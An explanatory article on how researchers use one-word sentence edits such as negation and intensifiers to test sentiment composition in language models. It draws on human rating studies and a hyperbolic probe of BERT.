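# Testing how contextual embeddings compose sentiment with one-word sentence edits

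## What a one-word edit can reveal about a model

"This is a good movie" becomes negative if one word is added ("This is not a good movie") or replaced ("This is a bad movie"). Researchers use sentences like these to study how language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text by predicting words) deal with sentiment, which is how positive or negative a text is. They change one word or a few, keep the rest of the sentence the same, and check whether something in the model changes with the sentiment. *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) uses these three sentences in a study of the language model BERT.

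Mohammad's 2020 survey, *Sentiment Analysis*, lists the usual ways to represent sentiment: as positive, negative or neutral; as a star rating; or as a score between 0 and 1. A scale from -1 to 1 is more convenient for studying negation, because 0 marks neutral and opposite sentiments differ only in sign. Mohammad also notes that a sentence's sentiment is not just the sum of its words' sentiments. "Not" has no strong sentiment of its own, yet "was good" and "was not good" should get different scores. Sentiment composition is the way the sentiment of a phrase or sentence arises from its words and how they combine.

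A model that composes sentiment should score "This is a good movie" well above zero and "This is a bad movie" well below it. "This is not a good movie" is harder because its only evaluative word is "good". Counting evaluative words would rate it positive, so the model has to use "not" to lower the score. How far the score should fall depends on what people mean by "not good", since the phrase logically fits a mediocre film as well as a bad one.

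### Vectors, layers and two kinds of model

Language models represent words as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Older systems stored one vector per word, called a static embedding, so "good" had the same vector in "a good movie" and "not a good movie". Any effect of "not" had to come from how the system later combined the vectors. "Good" and "bad" could also end up with similar static vectors, because systems usually derived these vectors from the contexts in which words occur, and antonyms occur in similar contexts. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) pointed out this problem in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*.

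Newer models compute a separate vector, called a contextual embedding, for each word in each sentence. They do this in layers. Layer 0 holds a starting vector that does not depend on the sentence. Each later layer recalculates every word's vector using other words' vectors from the layer below. By the upper layers, the vector for "good" reflects much of the surrounding context.

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much a word's vector changes with context. In three models of the time, the vectors of the same word in different sentences grew less alike towards the top layers. On average, the best single fixed vector for a word would account for less than 5% of the variation in its contextual vectors. Ethayarajh also found that the angle between vectors, the usual measure of similarity, can mislead. In the last layer of GPT-2, any two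 words had almost perfectly similar vectors, so a high similarity there means very little unless it is compared with the similarity of random words.

Movement of a word's vector after a one-word edit is, on its own, weak evidence that the model has registered a change in sentiment. The vector for "good" will probably move if "This is good" becomes "That is good", even though the sentiment is the same. Researchers therefore need to check whether the vector moved towards negative sentiment, which requires a way to measure sentiment from a vector. They often use a probe, a small model trained on embeddings to predict a property such as sentiment.

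Sentiment readings from each layer can show composition in progress. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) shows these readings at all 12 layers of GPT-2 small for the text "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I am not uncertain". The readings at "fail", "doubt" and "uncertain" start negative and shift to positive over the layers. This is only an illustration of the idea, since it covers one text in one small model.

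A one-word edit can affect different words' vectors in BERT than in GPT-2 because the two models use context differently. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT by hiding 15% of the words or word pieces in each text and having the model fill them in. In BERT, each word's vector can use context from both sides. GPT-type models learn to predict the next word, and each word's vector depends only on that word and the ones before it. BERT's base version has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, and its large version has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per vector.

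In a GPT-type model, the vectors for "This" and "is" are identical at every layer in "This is a good movie" and "This is not a good movie", because "not" comes later, while in BERT they can differ. An experimenter with a GPT-type model therefore has to look at "good" or a later word, often the last one, where the model makes its prediction. With BERT, it makes sense to look at every word.

GPT-type models now dominate the field. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, attribute this to their ability to generate text, but note that BERT's base version had 90 million downloads in March 2025 alone. New BERT-type models still appear, though *UltraBERT* (2026) describes their development as slower. Weller and colleagues also trained pairs of models, one of each type, on the same data and with the same layer structure, at sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The BERT-type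 models did better at classification and the GPT-type models at generating text. Sentiment labelling is a classification task, so a finding about how one type handles "not" may not hold for the other.

### Minimal pairs

"This is a good movie" and "This is a bad movie" form a minimal pair, meaning two sentences that differ only in the feature under test. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) traces the systematic use of such pairs on language models to Marvin and Linzen's 2018 tests of grammar. The best-known collection, *BLiMP* (2019), has 67 types of pair, each isolating one contrast, with 1,000 pairs per type. A model gets a point for each pair in which it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

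Sentiment edits also use pairs of sentences, but both sentences are grammatical, and the experimenter tests whether the model's reading of sentiment differs between them in the right direction.

Keeping everything else equal takes some care. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) identifies sentence length and word frequency as factors the experimenter must control. Negation makes length hard to control because "not" adds a word. With a verb like "likes", even more changes: "She likes it" becomes "She does not like it", with two new words and a changed verb. For its English pairs, *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) avoids the verb problem by using only frames such as "is" plus an adjective, or "can" plus a verb, where "not" can be added without changing the other words. The same is true of "This is a good movie", although the negated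 sentence is still one word longer.

A one-word edit should also leave part of a sentence's meaning unchanged. *"Not not bad" is not "bad"* (2013), a paper on how vectors should represent negation, observes that a car that is not blue is still a car, and a film that is not good is still a film. Negation should change the value of an attribute, such as color or quality, but keep the subject. If adding "not" scrambled the whole sentence's representation, the sentiment score might well drop for reasons unrelated to negation.

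### Three places to measure the effect

Researchers can look for the effect of an edit in the vectors, in the model's internal computation, or in its answer. They usually use a probe to study the vectors. To study the computation, they often use activation patching, which involves running the model on both sentences, copying some internal values from one run into the other, and checking whether the output changes. If it does, the output depends on those values. To study the answer, they ask the model for a label or a next word.

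These measurements can give conflicting results for the same edit. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took all three in *How Language Models Process Negation*, using prompts about facts and categories rather than sentiment. They put each of 162 questions into four templates, which gave 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". "Frog" is a suitable completion for the first prompt, and "mammal" for the second.

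They first looked at Llama-3.1-8B's vector for the last word of the phrase after "not". By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell from that vector, with close to perfect accuracy, whether the prompt contained "not". They then patched and disabled attention, the component that moves information between words, and found that attention in the middle layers mattered most for negation. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply when they disabled attention around layer 14 and rose when they disabled it around layer 17. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) similarly applies patching to matched plain and negated prompts.

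The models' answers looked much worse than their vectors. Across six models, the right word beat the wrong one on 92% to 97% of plain prompts but on only 45% to 58% of negated ones. Adding "not" shifted the model's preference towards the right answer in 95% to 98% of pairs, but often by too little for the right word to win. Zhou and colleagues trace the shortfall to attention in the later layers, which promotes words associated with "amphibian" even when the prompt contains "not".

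The answer to "does the model handle negation?" therefore depends on where in the model one looks and whether a shift in the right direction is enough. The layer 4 result shows that a classifier can detect "not" in a vector, but not that the model has combined it with "amphibian". Zhou and colleagues locate that combination later, in the middle layers. A sentiment test also has to distinguish detecting "not" from applying it.

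### The four-sentence design

A model can score "This is a good movie" as positive and "This is not a good movie" as negative without representing how "not" changes the meaning of "good". It could just add up fixed word scores. If "good" scores 0.3 and "not" scores -0.5, "not good" comes out at -0.2. A model could learn a negative score for "not" simply because people use the word more in complaints than in praise.

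Giving "not" a negative score fails on "This is not a bad movie". The adding model scores "bad" at -0.3 and "not bad" at -0.8, so it rates a mild compliment as more negative than "bad". No other score for "not" would work for both "not good" and "not bad", because in an adding model "not" shifts every sentence by the same amount, so it can't lower "good" and raise "bad".

This is why the four-sentence design puts "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad" into the same sentence frame. The table shows how three kinds of model would respond.

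| Edit | Ignores "not" | Treats "not" as a negative word | Applies "not" to the adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" to "not good" | no change | score falls | score falls |
| "bad" to "not bad" | no change | score falls | score rises |

Only the second row separates the last two columns. Testing "bad" and "not bad" alone would not be enough, though, because a model in which "not" raised every score would pass. Adding "not" also lengthens the sentence, but any effect of length should be about equal in both rows, so it can't easily explain a fall in one and a rise in the other. An inserted word that merely made the model less confident could still produce this pattern by pulling both scores towards zero. Ruling this out requires control sentences with a neutral word in place of "not".

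Socher and colleagues used this reasoning in 2013, before BERT. They considered a model that "simply makes phrases very negative" whenever a negation appears, and they tested negated positive and negated negative sentences separately. For 21 positive sentences and their negations, they counted how often a model correctly switched from positive to negative. For negative sentences, they checked only whether negation made the model's output less negative, because a film that is "not terrible" need not be good.

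In a comparison of four models, negating positive sentences lowered the average positive reading in all four, by between 0.16 and 0.57. When negative sentences were negated, only the paper's new model moved noticeably in the right direction, by 0.35, while the other three shifted by 0.01 or less either way. Testing only the positive sentences would have missed this difference. The new model also got the most individual cases right, with 71.4% of the negated positives and 81.8% of the negated negatives. The sets were tiny, though. The percentages for the negative sentences fit a set of 11, in which case 81.8% is nine sentences.

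What a one-word edit reveals depends on which sentences one compares. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) plotted phrase vectors from models they had trained on movie-review sentences labelled by Socher and colleagues. "Not good" landed among the negative words, and "not bad" also landed nearer to them than to the positive words. A model that merely detects "not" could produce this result, but Li and colleagues connect it with an asymmetry linguists had long described, in which negating "bad" changes sentiment less than negating "good". Comparing "not bad" with the positive words can't distinguish these explanations, so one has to check whether it is more positive than "bad".

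*Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence* (2022), a study of an older type of network, did compare adjectives with and without "not". It found that "not" tended to make positive adjectives less positive and negative ones less negative, as in the table's last column. "Very" tended to strengthen both, making "good" more positive and "bad" more negative. No fixed score for "very" could produce both effects either.

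Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024) ran the same test on people in *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*. They combined "not" with pairs of opposites such as "good" and "bad" to see whether negation leaves an adjective's meaning unchanged, weakens it, inverts it, or turns it into something else. Participants moved "not good" towards "bad" and "not bad" towards "good", but on average stopped short of the opposite. A model that scores "not bad" between "bad" and "good" is consistent with those readers' judgments, even if its score would be wrong under a strict positive-or-negative label.

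## How people rate negated and intensified words

The right answer for "good" and "bad" is obvious, but testing a language model on "not good" requires knowing how far below "good" people place it. Some researchers have proposed simple rules that calculate the score of "not good" from the score of "good", and others have asked people to rate such phrases. The rules still matter because researchers can easily build one into a test without saying so. For example, marking a model wrong for scoring "not good" slightly above "bad" assumes that "not" turns a word into its opposite.

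### Two rules for "not"

Early sentiment programs often just counted the positive and negative words in a text. Polanyi and Zaenen, in *Contextual Valence Shifters*, argued that this often gives wrong results because nearby words change a word's sentiment. They used a scale with three positive and three negative values, on which "clever" scores 2 and "not clever" scores -2. "Not" changes the sign and nothing else. This is the reversal model, where w is any word or phrase:

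score(not w) = -score(w)

*A Survey on the Role of Negation in Sentiment Analysis*, by Wiegand, Balahur and colleagues, describes Polanyi and Zaenen's 2004 proposal as the first computational model of negation to build on scores for individual words. Polanyi and Zaenen did not implement it. Kennedy and Inkpen later tested a nearly identical rule on whole documents and found that handling negation words mattered more than handling words like "rather", which only weaken a judgment.

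Reversal runs into trouble with strong words. Taboada, Brooke and colleagues (2011), in *Lexicon-Based Methods for Sentiment Analysis*, built a sentiment program around a dictionary of words scored from -5 to 5. "Excellent" scores 5, so reversal puts "not excellent" at -5, level with "atrocious". It also puts "not excellent" below "not good", which comes out at -3, although "not excellent" sounds like the milder criticism. Taboada and colleagues therefore moved the score a fixed distance towards the opposite pole. This is the shift model:

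score(not w) = score(w) - sign(score(w)) × b

The sign is 1 for a positive word and -1 for a negative word, so the formula lowers positive scores by b and raises negative scores by b. Taboada and colleagues set b to 4, so "excellent" goes from 5 to 1, "good" from 3 to -1, and "sleazy" from -3 to 1. One sentence from their collection of reviews calls an actress "not terrific" but "not terrible" either. The shift model scores the two phrases at 1 and -1, which fits a lukewarm opinion, while reversal scores them at -5 and 5.

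Reversal and the shift model both lower "good" and raise "bad", so both pass the four-sentence design. Reversal moves a word by twice its score, so strong words move furthest, while the shift model moves every word the same distance. The shift model therefore handles weak words poorly. It lowers "acceptable" from 1 to -3, which makes "not acceptable" worse than "not good".

The rules also give different scores for "not very good". In Taboada and colleagues' program, "very" adds 25% to a word's score, so "very good" scores 3.75. Reversal then gives "not very good" -3.75, which is lower than its score for "not good", while the shift model gives it -0.25, which is higher. Taboada and colleagues took the reversal result as a sign that the rule was fundamentally flawed, but thought that adjusting the numbers could probably fix the shift model's problems.

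### Checking the rules against people

Taboada and colleagues then paired negated words with words of the opposite sentiment and asked online workers which was stronger, or whether they were equally strong. For pairs of a negated positive word and a negative word, the shift model matched 45.2% of the answers, while reversal matched 33.4%, no better than random guessing among the three options. No rule could have matched every answer, because two workers judging the same pair agreed only 51.2% of the time.

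Neither rule predicted how workers ranked negated negative words. Workers placed these above positive words only about 5% of the time, mostly when the positive word was very weak. Taboada and colleagues concluded that negating a negative word almost never expresses anything truly positive, except in set phrases such as "not bad".

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2014) ran a larger test in *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Negation Words on Sentiment*. They took 2,261 negated phrases from movie reviews, with the ratings that Socher and colleagues had gathered from people for every phrase, and used 1,845 to fit the models and 416 to test them. On a scale from 0 to 1, random guesses were off by an average of 0.280, reversal by 0.148 and the shift model by 0.145, so the choice between reversal and shift made very little difference.

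Zhu and colleagues then fitted the shift model with a separate b for each combination of negator and sentiment, so that "never" could move positive and negative phrases by different amounts. This reduced the error to 0.139. Memorizing the scores of phrases in the fitting data reduced it further, to 0.122. The neural network from Socher and colleagues' 2013 paper, which represents the negated words themselves as well as their score, had an error of 0.110. Information about which words were negated therefore helped much more than a better formula for "not".

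### Scoring phrases by comparison

In *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2016) measured the effect of such words by collecting a list of 3,207 terms called SCL-NMA. The list has 1,621 common positive and negative words and 1,586 phrases that combine these words with 64 modifiers. The modifiers include negators such as "no" and "never", modal verbs such as "can" and "might", and degree adverbs such as "very" and "fairly". Since the list scores both the word and the phrase, subtracting the word's score from the phrase's score gives the modifier's effect. Mohammad notes that the list was also an official test set in SemEval-2016, where the task was to predict phrase scores automatically.

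People asked to rate thousands of terms on a numerical scale find it hard to stay consistent, and many use only part of the scale. Kiritchenko and Mohammad used best-worst scaling instead, in which each annotator sees four terms and picks the most positive and the most negative. A term's score, which ranges from -1 to 1, is the proportion of times annotators picked it as most positive minus the proportion of times they picked it as most negative.

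Ten people judged each of the 6,414 sets of four terms, and each term appeared in about eight sets. A term judged most positive 50 times and most negative 10 times out of 80 would score (50 - 10) / 80 = 0.5. Scores are relative to the other terms in the list. "Good" scores 0.556 because annotators often judged it more positive than the terms shown with it, and it would have scored lower in a list with more strongly positive words.

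Kiritchenko and Mohammad discarded all answers from annotators who got fewer than 70% of a set of check questions right. About 80% of individual answers matched the majority's choice, but the combined scores were far more stable. When they randomly split the ten answers to each question into two halves and scored the terms from each half, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement.

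They also estimated the least perceptible difference, the smallest gap between two scores that people reliably notice. For each gap size, they calculated how often annotators ranked the higher-scoring term above the lower-scoring one. This should happen about half the time when there is no gap, and more often as the gap grows. For gaps of 0.069 or more, the rate was above 50% with 99.9% confidence. This standard is lenient, since annotators as a group only have to do reliably better than chance. If a modifier changes a word's score by less than 0.069, this method can't detect the effect.

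### How far modifiers move a word

The table gives the average effect of each group of modifiers on clearly positive words (0.3 or above) and clearly negative words (-0.3 or below). A rise or fall counts only if it is at least 0.069. Degree adverbs push words in both directions, so their average uses only the size of each change.

| Modifier | Average change, positive words | Rises and falls | Average change, negative words | Rises and falls |
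|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negators | -0.926 | 1 rise, 264 falls (265 phrases) | +0.791 | 71 rises, 0 falls (71 phrases) |
| Modal verbs | -0.317 | 9 rises, 231 falls (258 phrases) | +0.238 | 54 rises, 8 falls (72 phrases) |
| Degree adverbs | 0.201 either way | 106 rises, 212 falls (435 phrases) | 0.166 either way | 42 rises, 68 falls (163 phrases) |

In 335 of 336 phrases with negators, the score moved in the direction predicted in the four-sentence design for a reader who applies "not" to the adjective. The size of the shift was less regular. Negators moved positive words further than negative ones, which fits the asymmetry that Li and colleagues mentioned when they explained why "not bad" landed near the negative words.

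The averages are close to Taboada and colleagues' guess. Their b of 4 on a scale that ends at 5 corresponds to 0.8 on a scale that ends at 1. But the two scales come from different procedures, so the match may be partly luck.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad rejected both the reversal model and the shift model. Negation moved strong words further than weak ones, which contradicts the shift model, but it moved them much less than reversal requires. A word that scores 0.8 would have to fall by 1.6 to reach −0.8. Positive words fell by 0.926 on average, which is a full reversal only for a word that starts at 0.463.

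The effect of negation also depended on the negator. On average, "will not be" lowered ratings of positive words the most, by 1.066, compared with 0.959 for "not", 0.758 for "may not", and 0.650 for "never", which had the smallest effect. Tense made little difference, as "not" and "was not" differed by only 0.03 to 0.05. Most of these averages come from 6 to 15 phrases, so small differences between negators mean little.

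Reversal predicts that "not very" lowers positive words more than "not" does, and the shift model predicts that it lowers them less. In people's ratings, "not very" lowered positive words by 0.961 on average, practically the same as "not". This supports neither prediction, although the comparison is rough because the two averages cover different words (14 for "not very" and 45 for "not").

### "Never easy", "never good" and "never better"

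Kiritchenko and Mohammad's best example of the rules' limits pairs one negator with three words that have similar scores. The predictions in the table below use b = 0.926, the average fall for positive words.

| Word | Score alone | Reversal predicts | Shift predicts | People's score with "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | 0.598 | -0.598 | -0.328 | -0.112 |
| good | 0.556 | -0.556 | -0.370 | -0.542 |
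| better | 0.486 | -0.486 | -0.440 | 0.666 |

Reversal predicts the rating of "never good" to within 0.014 but makes "never easy" far too negative. The shift model is closer on "never easy", with an error of 0.216, and misses "never good" by 0.172. All of these errors except reversal's 0.014 are larger than the least perceptible difference.

No single value of b makes the shift model match people's scores for both "never easy" and "never good". The value 0.926 is an average over all negators, and "never" is a weak one, with an average of 0.650. With b = 0.650, the model puts "never easy" at -0.052, imperceptibly different from people's score, but it puts "never good" at -0.094, while people put it at -0.542.

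A formula that uses only a word's score is unlikely to do better. The scores for "easy" and "good" are 0.042 apart, which is less than people can reliably notice, so any smooth formula will give the two words nearly the same score after "never". But people's scores for "never easy" and "never good" are 0.430 apart. That difference has to come from what the words mean, perhaps because something that is "never easy", like raising children, can still be worthwhile, while "never good" is hard to read favorably.

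Both rules miss the score for "never better" by more than 1.1 on a scale only 2 wide, but for a different reason. The phrase is an idiom for feeling as well as one ever has, and people scored it above "better" itself. It must also be the only one of the 265 negated positive phrases to score above its original word, since "never" was the only negator on the list to raise a positive word. Without it, the average for "never" would be about -0.79 rather than -0.650.

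A language model trained on a lot of English should interpret the idiom correctly. A test that puts "never" in front of each word in a list of positive words and labels every result negative will count that correct interpretation as an error.

### Words that strengthen or weaken

Early rules treated adverbs such as "very" as simpler than "not". Polanyi and Zaenen raised or lowered the strength of a word's score by one point, so "deeply suspicious" scored -3 where "suspicious" scored -2, and "rather efficient" scored 1 where "efficient" scored 2. Taboada and colleagues pointed out that adverbs differ in strength and that "truly" should add more to "fantastic" than to "okay". They gave each adverb a percentage, such as 15% for "really", 25% for "very" and -50% for "slightly". "Good" scores 3, so "really very good" scores 3 × 1.25 × 1.15, or about 4.3.

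Taboada and colleagues showed workers 500 pairs of modifiers attached to the word "likeable" and asked which one in each pair was stronger. The answers were very noisy but broadly followed the percentages. Words like "barely" and "almost" were hard to judge without context.

In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's scores, degree adverbs shifted positive words by 0.201 on average and negative words by 0.166, roughly a fifth of the shift from negators. Many phrases did not differ perceptibly in sentiment from the word alone. The paper reports the share as 35% for positive words and 37% for negative words, but the counts in its own table, reproduced above, give 27% and 33%.

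The direction of an adverb's effect also varied. "Certainly" made "important" more positive by about 0.21, but made "hope" less positive by about 0.31. "Highly" was the only adverb that consistently and significantly raised the ratings of positive words. "Extremely" and "very very" significantly lowered the ratings of negative words. "Too", "probably", "fairly" and "relatively" consistently made positive words less positive. "Less" lowered positive words by 0.835, so it behaves more like "not" than like "fairly". Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that "barely" and "unlikely" shifted sentiment in movie reviews about as much as ordinary negators did.

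Strengthening words may have small effects partly because the scale stops at 1. A word that already scores 0.9 can rise by at most 0.1, however strong the adverb. This limit can't be the whole explanation, since "good" at 0.556 and "easy" at 0.598 have plenty of room to rise.

Modal verbs had a clearer effect than degree adverbs, but here too rules can overestimate the effect. Polanyi and Zaenen proposed setting evaluative words to zero in hypothetical sentences, because "If Mary were a terrible person" doesn't call Mary terrible. Taboada and colleagues' program ignores the sentiment of most words in the same clause as a modal, so it gives "great" no weight in "This should have been a great movie". In the ratings, modals lowered positive words by only 0.317 on average, which leaves "good" clearly positive. "Would have been" lowered them most, by 0.491.

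Modifiers also interact. "Would be very easy" scores 0.431, well below plain "easy" at 0.598, because the hedge "would be" lowers the score more than "very" raises it. So when a sentence edit inserts an intensifier along with another word, the other word can lower the score.

### Watching people interpret "not good"

Zuanazzi and colleagues recorded how participants reached their ratings as well as the ratings themselves. Adding "not" to "good" moved ratings towards "bad", but not all the way. The study used six pairs of opposites: bad/good, ugly/beautiful, sad/happy, cold/hot, slow/fast and small/big. Two positions before each adjective each held "really", "not" or a blank placeholder. Using every combination made 108 phrases, such as "really not bad".

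The analysis covered 78 online participants. They saw each phrase one word at a time, a quarter of a second per word, and moved the mouse from a neutral starting point to a place on a ten-point scale that ran, for example, from "bad" to "good". The researchers recorded the path of the mouse as well as its endpoint.

For phrases without "not", people moved the mouse towards the adjective's side of the scale from about 300 milliseconds after the adjective appeared, and it stayed there. For phrases with "not", they first moved it towards the adjective's side, between 450 and 580 milliseconds, and began moving it towards the opposite side only at 700 milliseconds. On average, people briefly treated "not good" like "good" before correcting themselves. They also took longer to respond to negated phrases.

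The final positions varied more for negated phrases than for plain ones, which matches the low agreement among Taboada and colleagues' workers. The human answer for "not good" is therefore better described as a range than as a single point.

To keep people engaged, the researchers told them when an answer was wrong. For phrases with two modifiers, such as "really not good", answers in the outer fifth at either end of the scale counted as wrong. The analysis left out all trials with negative feedback, which made it more likely that people would appear to avoid the extremes for those phrases. Zuanazzi and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 55 new participants and gave no feedback on meaning. Participants again moved the mouse first towards the adjective, then towards its opposite, and stopped short, but they turned later, at around 910 milliseconds.

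In a separate experiment, 26 people read similar phrases while the researchers recorded their brain activity with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. The phrases used four pairs of opposites: bad and good, cool and warm, quiet and loud, dark and bright. After each phrase, participants saw a number and said whether it fitted the phrase's meaning on a scale from 0 to 8.

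Zuanazzi and colleagues trained a simple classifier, like a probe on a language model's embeddings, to tell from the brain activity whether the adjective came from the low end of a scale ("bad") or the high end ("good"). They trained it only on phrases without "not" and then applied it to phrases with "not". If the brain turned "not bad" into "good", the classifier should have labelled "not bad" as high. Instead, it labelled "not bad" as low in several stretches between 130 and 550 milliseconds after the adjective appeared.

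The brain's response to "bad" stayed recognisable after "not". To see whether it was weaker, the researchers trained one classifier on phrases with and without "not", then tested it on each type separately. Between 130 and 190 milliseconds, the classifier was less accurate on negated phrases. They concluded that negation weakens the representation of an adjective rather than inverting it.

The evidence for weakening is thinner than the evidence against inversion. It rests on a 60-millisecond window with a p-value of 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers found no difference after 500 milliseconds. In *"Not" in the Brain and Behavior*, a commentary on the study, Coopmans, Mai and Martin (2024) also note that "good" should produce a similar response in different phrases simply because it looks the same. They find it more interesting that "not" changed the response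 at all, and leave open whether this change makes "not good" mean something different from "bad".

The brain data and the mouse data also differ. In the mouse experiments, people placed negated adjectives on the opposite side of the scale from the adjective itself. The brain recordings showed no such crossing, perhaps because people in the MEG task had to give a judgment only 1.85 seconds after the adjective appeared. "Weakens rather than inverts" therefore means that early brain activity for "not good" still looks like "good", while the final interpretation has moved most of the way to "bad". Coopmans and colleagues add that "not good" typically lies closer to "bad" than to "good".

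Zuanazzi and colleagues draw on linguistics for a plausible explanation of why negation does not fully reverse a word's meaning. A speaker who means "good" can just say "good", so choosing the longer "not bad" suggests that the speaker means something weaker. The same reasoning applies to understatements such as "not unhappy", but it should not apply to pairs with no middle ground. Zhu and colleagues give the example that "not alive" means "dead", while "not tall" does not always mean "short". Zuanazzi and colleagues tested only pairs with a middle ground, and most sentiment words belong to such pairs.

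### Consequences for scoring a model

A model that reproduced Kiritchenko and Mohammad's ratings exactly could still fail a test of sentiment composition. If the test required negation to fully reverse a word's rating, with the least perceptible difference as its margin of error, the model would pass on "never good" but fail on "never easy" and "never better". If the test required every intensifier to raise the rating by 0.3, the model would fail on "certainly important", where people's rating rises by 0.21, and on most other phrases. These failures would be due to the test's assumptions, not the model's grasp of English.

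Sorting the scores into "positive" and "negative" doesn't solve the problem, because a model can get the label right and still be far from the human rating. People rate "never easy" at -0.112. A model that scores it at 0.05 gets the label wrong despite being only 0.16 away, while one that scores it at -0.9 gets the label right despite being 0.79 away and scoring a mild remark as a harsh one.

A test can fairly require a negator to move the score in the right direction, since people's ratings moved that way in 335 of 336 phrases and the exception is an idiom. For degree adverbs, even the direction depends on the adverb and the word, so the expected answer has to come from ratings of the phrase itself. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's annotators rated phrases outside sentences, so a researcher testing "This movie is not easy to watch" can't simply use their score for a negated "easy" and would do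 better to have people rate the whole sentence.

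## The 2021 experiment on BERT

Chen and Fu's 2021 study of BERT was mainly about grammar. Two years earlier, Hewitt and Manning had shown that a simple probe could recover much of a sentence's grammatical structure from BERT's vectors. Linguists often draw this structure as a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "This is a good movie", for example, "good" is linked to "movie". The probe mapped the vectors into a new space where words close together in the tree were also close together.

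Chen and colleagues suspected that syntax trees fit badly in the flat space used by the earlier probe, so they built one that uses hyperbolic space, which is curved. On BERT's seventh layer, it recovered 83.7% of the links in the trees, against 79.8% for the flat probe. They then trained the same kind of probe on sentiment and used it to examine a handful of edited sentences, including one with a double negation and one they called satire.

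### Hyperbolic space

If every node in a tree has two branches, the tenth level has 1,024 nodes and the twentieth has more than a million. In a flat plane, doubling a disc's radius multiplies its area by only four, so the outer levels of a large tree get crowded. In a hyperbolic plane with the standard curvature of -1, increasing a disc's radius from 10 to 20 multiplies its area by about 22,000.

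This can help a lot when the data really form a tree. *What Survives Composition?* (Alvarado, 2026), a survey of hyperbolic neural networks, cites a test by Nickel and Kiela on the nouns of WordNet, a dictionary that sorts words into categories and subcategories. They gave each noun a vector of five numbers and used the distances between nouns to predict missing links. The hyperbolic vectors scored 0.825 out of 1, while the flat ones scored 0.024.

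The Poincaré ball is a map of hyperbolic space. It fits the whole infinite space inside a ball of radius 1 by shrinking everything more and more towards the edge. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperbolic Large Language Models*, give the true distance between two points u and v on this map as:

d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

Here ‖u‖ is how far u appears to be from the centre of the map, and arcosh is a function that grows slowly, much like a logarithm. The denominator approaches zero as either point nears the edge, so distances there grow without limit. A point halfway to the edge is 1.10 from the centre, a point 0.9 of the way is 2.94 away, and a point 0.99 of the way is 5.29 away.

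The shortest path between two points near the edge bends inwards. If the points are far out in different directions, the path is almost as long as a trip to the centre and back out. Distances in a tree are similar, because getting from one branch to another means going back to where they part.

### From a word's vector to a verdict

The probe starts with the vector h that BERT computes for a word, which has 768 numbers in the base version. It multiplies h by a matrix P to get a shorter vector. In the grammar experiments this shorter vector had 64 numbers. The exponential map, written exp₀, then places it inside the ball:

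p = exp₀(Ph), where exp₀(v) = tanh(‖v‖) · v/‖v‖

The map keeps the vector's direction and shrinks its length to below 1. It places a vector of length 1 at 0.76 of the way from the centre to the edge, and one of length 3 at 0.995 of the way. Under the ball's distance metric, these points are 2 and 6 from the centre, exactly twice the original lengths.

A second matrix, Q, then moves the point within the ball:

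q = Q ⊗ p

The symbol ⊗ means undoing the exponential map, multiplying by Q, and applying the map again. The undoing cancels the map from the previous step, so q is exp₀(QPh), and a single matrix could replace Q and P. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the second step is redundant in theory, and say they kept it mainly to make training numerically stable. Alvarado shows that the same cancellation happens in any stack of layers that all map in and out of hyperbolic space at the same point. In effect, the Poincaré probe multiplies each vector by a matrix and then measures distance with an unusual formula.

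The distances it measures run to two class points, c_pos for positive sentiment and c_neg for negative. The original paper calls them "meta-embeddings". A sentence gets two scores, each summed over all its words:

score(positive) = Σ d(qᵢ, c_neg)

score(negative) = Σ d(qᵢ, c_pos)

Each score uses the distance to the point for the opposite class, so a sentence scores high on "positive" when its words lie far from the negative point. The softmax function turns the two scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the matrices, and in one version the class points too, to raise the probability of the correct label.

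Only the difference between the two scores affects the result, so each word contributes its distance to the negative point minus its distance to the positive point. In the version with fixed class points, the points lie 2 from the centre on opposite sides. A word halfway between the centre and the positive point is 3 from the negative point and 1 from the positive point, so it contributes +2. A word at the centre contributes 0. If the contributions in a sentence add up to 3, the probe gives the sentence a 95% chance of being positive. No word can contribute more than 4 in either direction, because the class points are 4 apart.

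### A probe that cannot compose

The probe computes the vote for "good" from the vector for "good" alone, so it can't account for how words affect each other. With static vectors, it would be the adding model described earlier, which can't get both "not good" and "not bad" right. If the probe gets both right with BERT's vectors, BERT must already have adjusted those vectors to the context.

This restriction is the best feature of the design, because a probe with a small network that reads the words in order could learn from the sentiment labels what "not" does. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem when they added such a network in their grammar experiments. They tested it on vectors from an older model, ELMo, that carry no information about context and so should reveal little about grammar. The share of correct links rose from 20.1% to 68.4% for the flat probe and from 19.3% to 74.1%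 for the Poincaré probe. The enlarged probes had learned grammar themselves instead of finding it in the vectors.

The votes of individual words are harder to interpret, because the training data labels whole sentences and the probe is trained only to get the total right. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that BERT encodes a fine-grained sentiment for each word. But each BERT vector draws on the whole sentence, so a word's position mixes its own sentiment with that of the words around it. For example, "movie" may get a negative vote just because it appears in a negative sentence.

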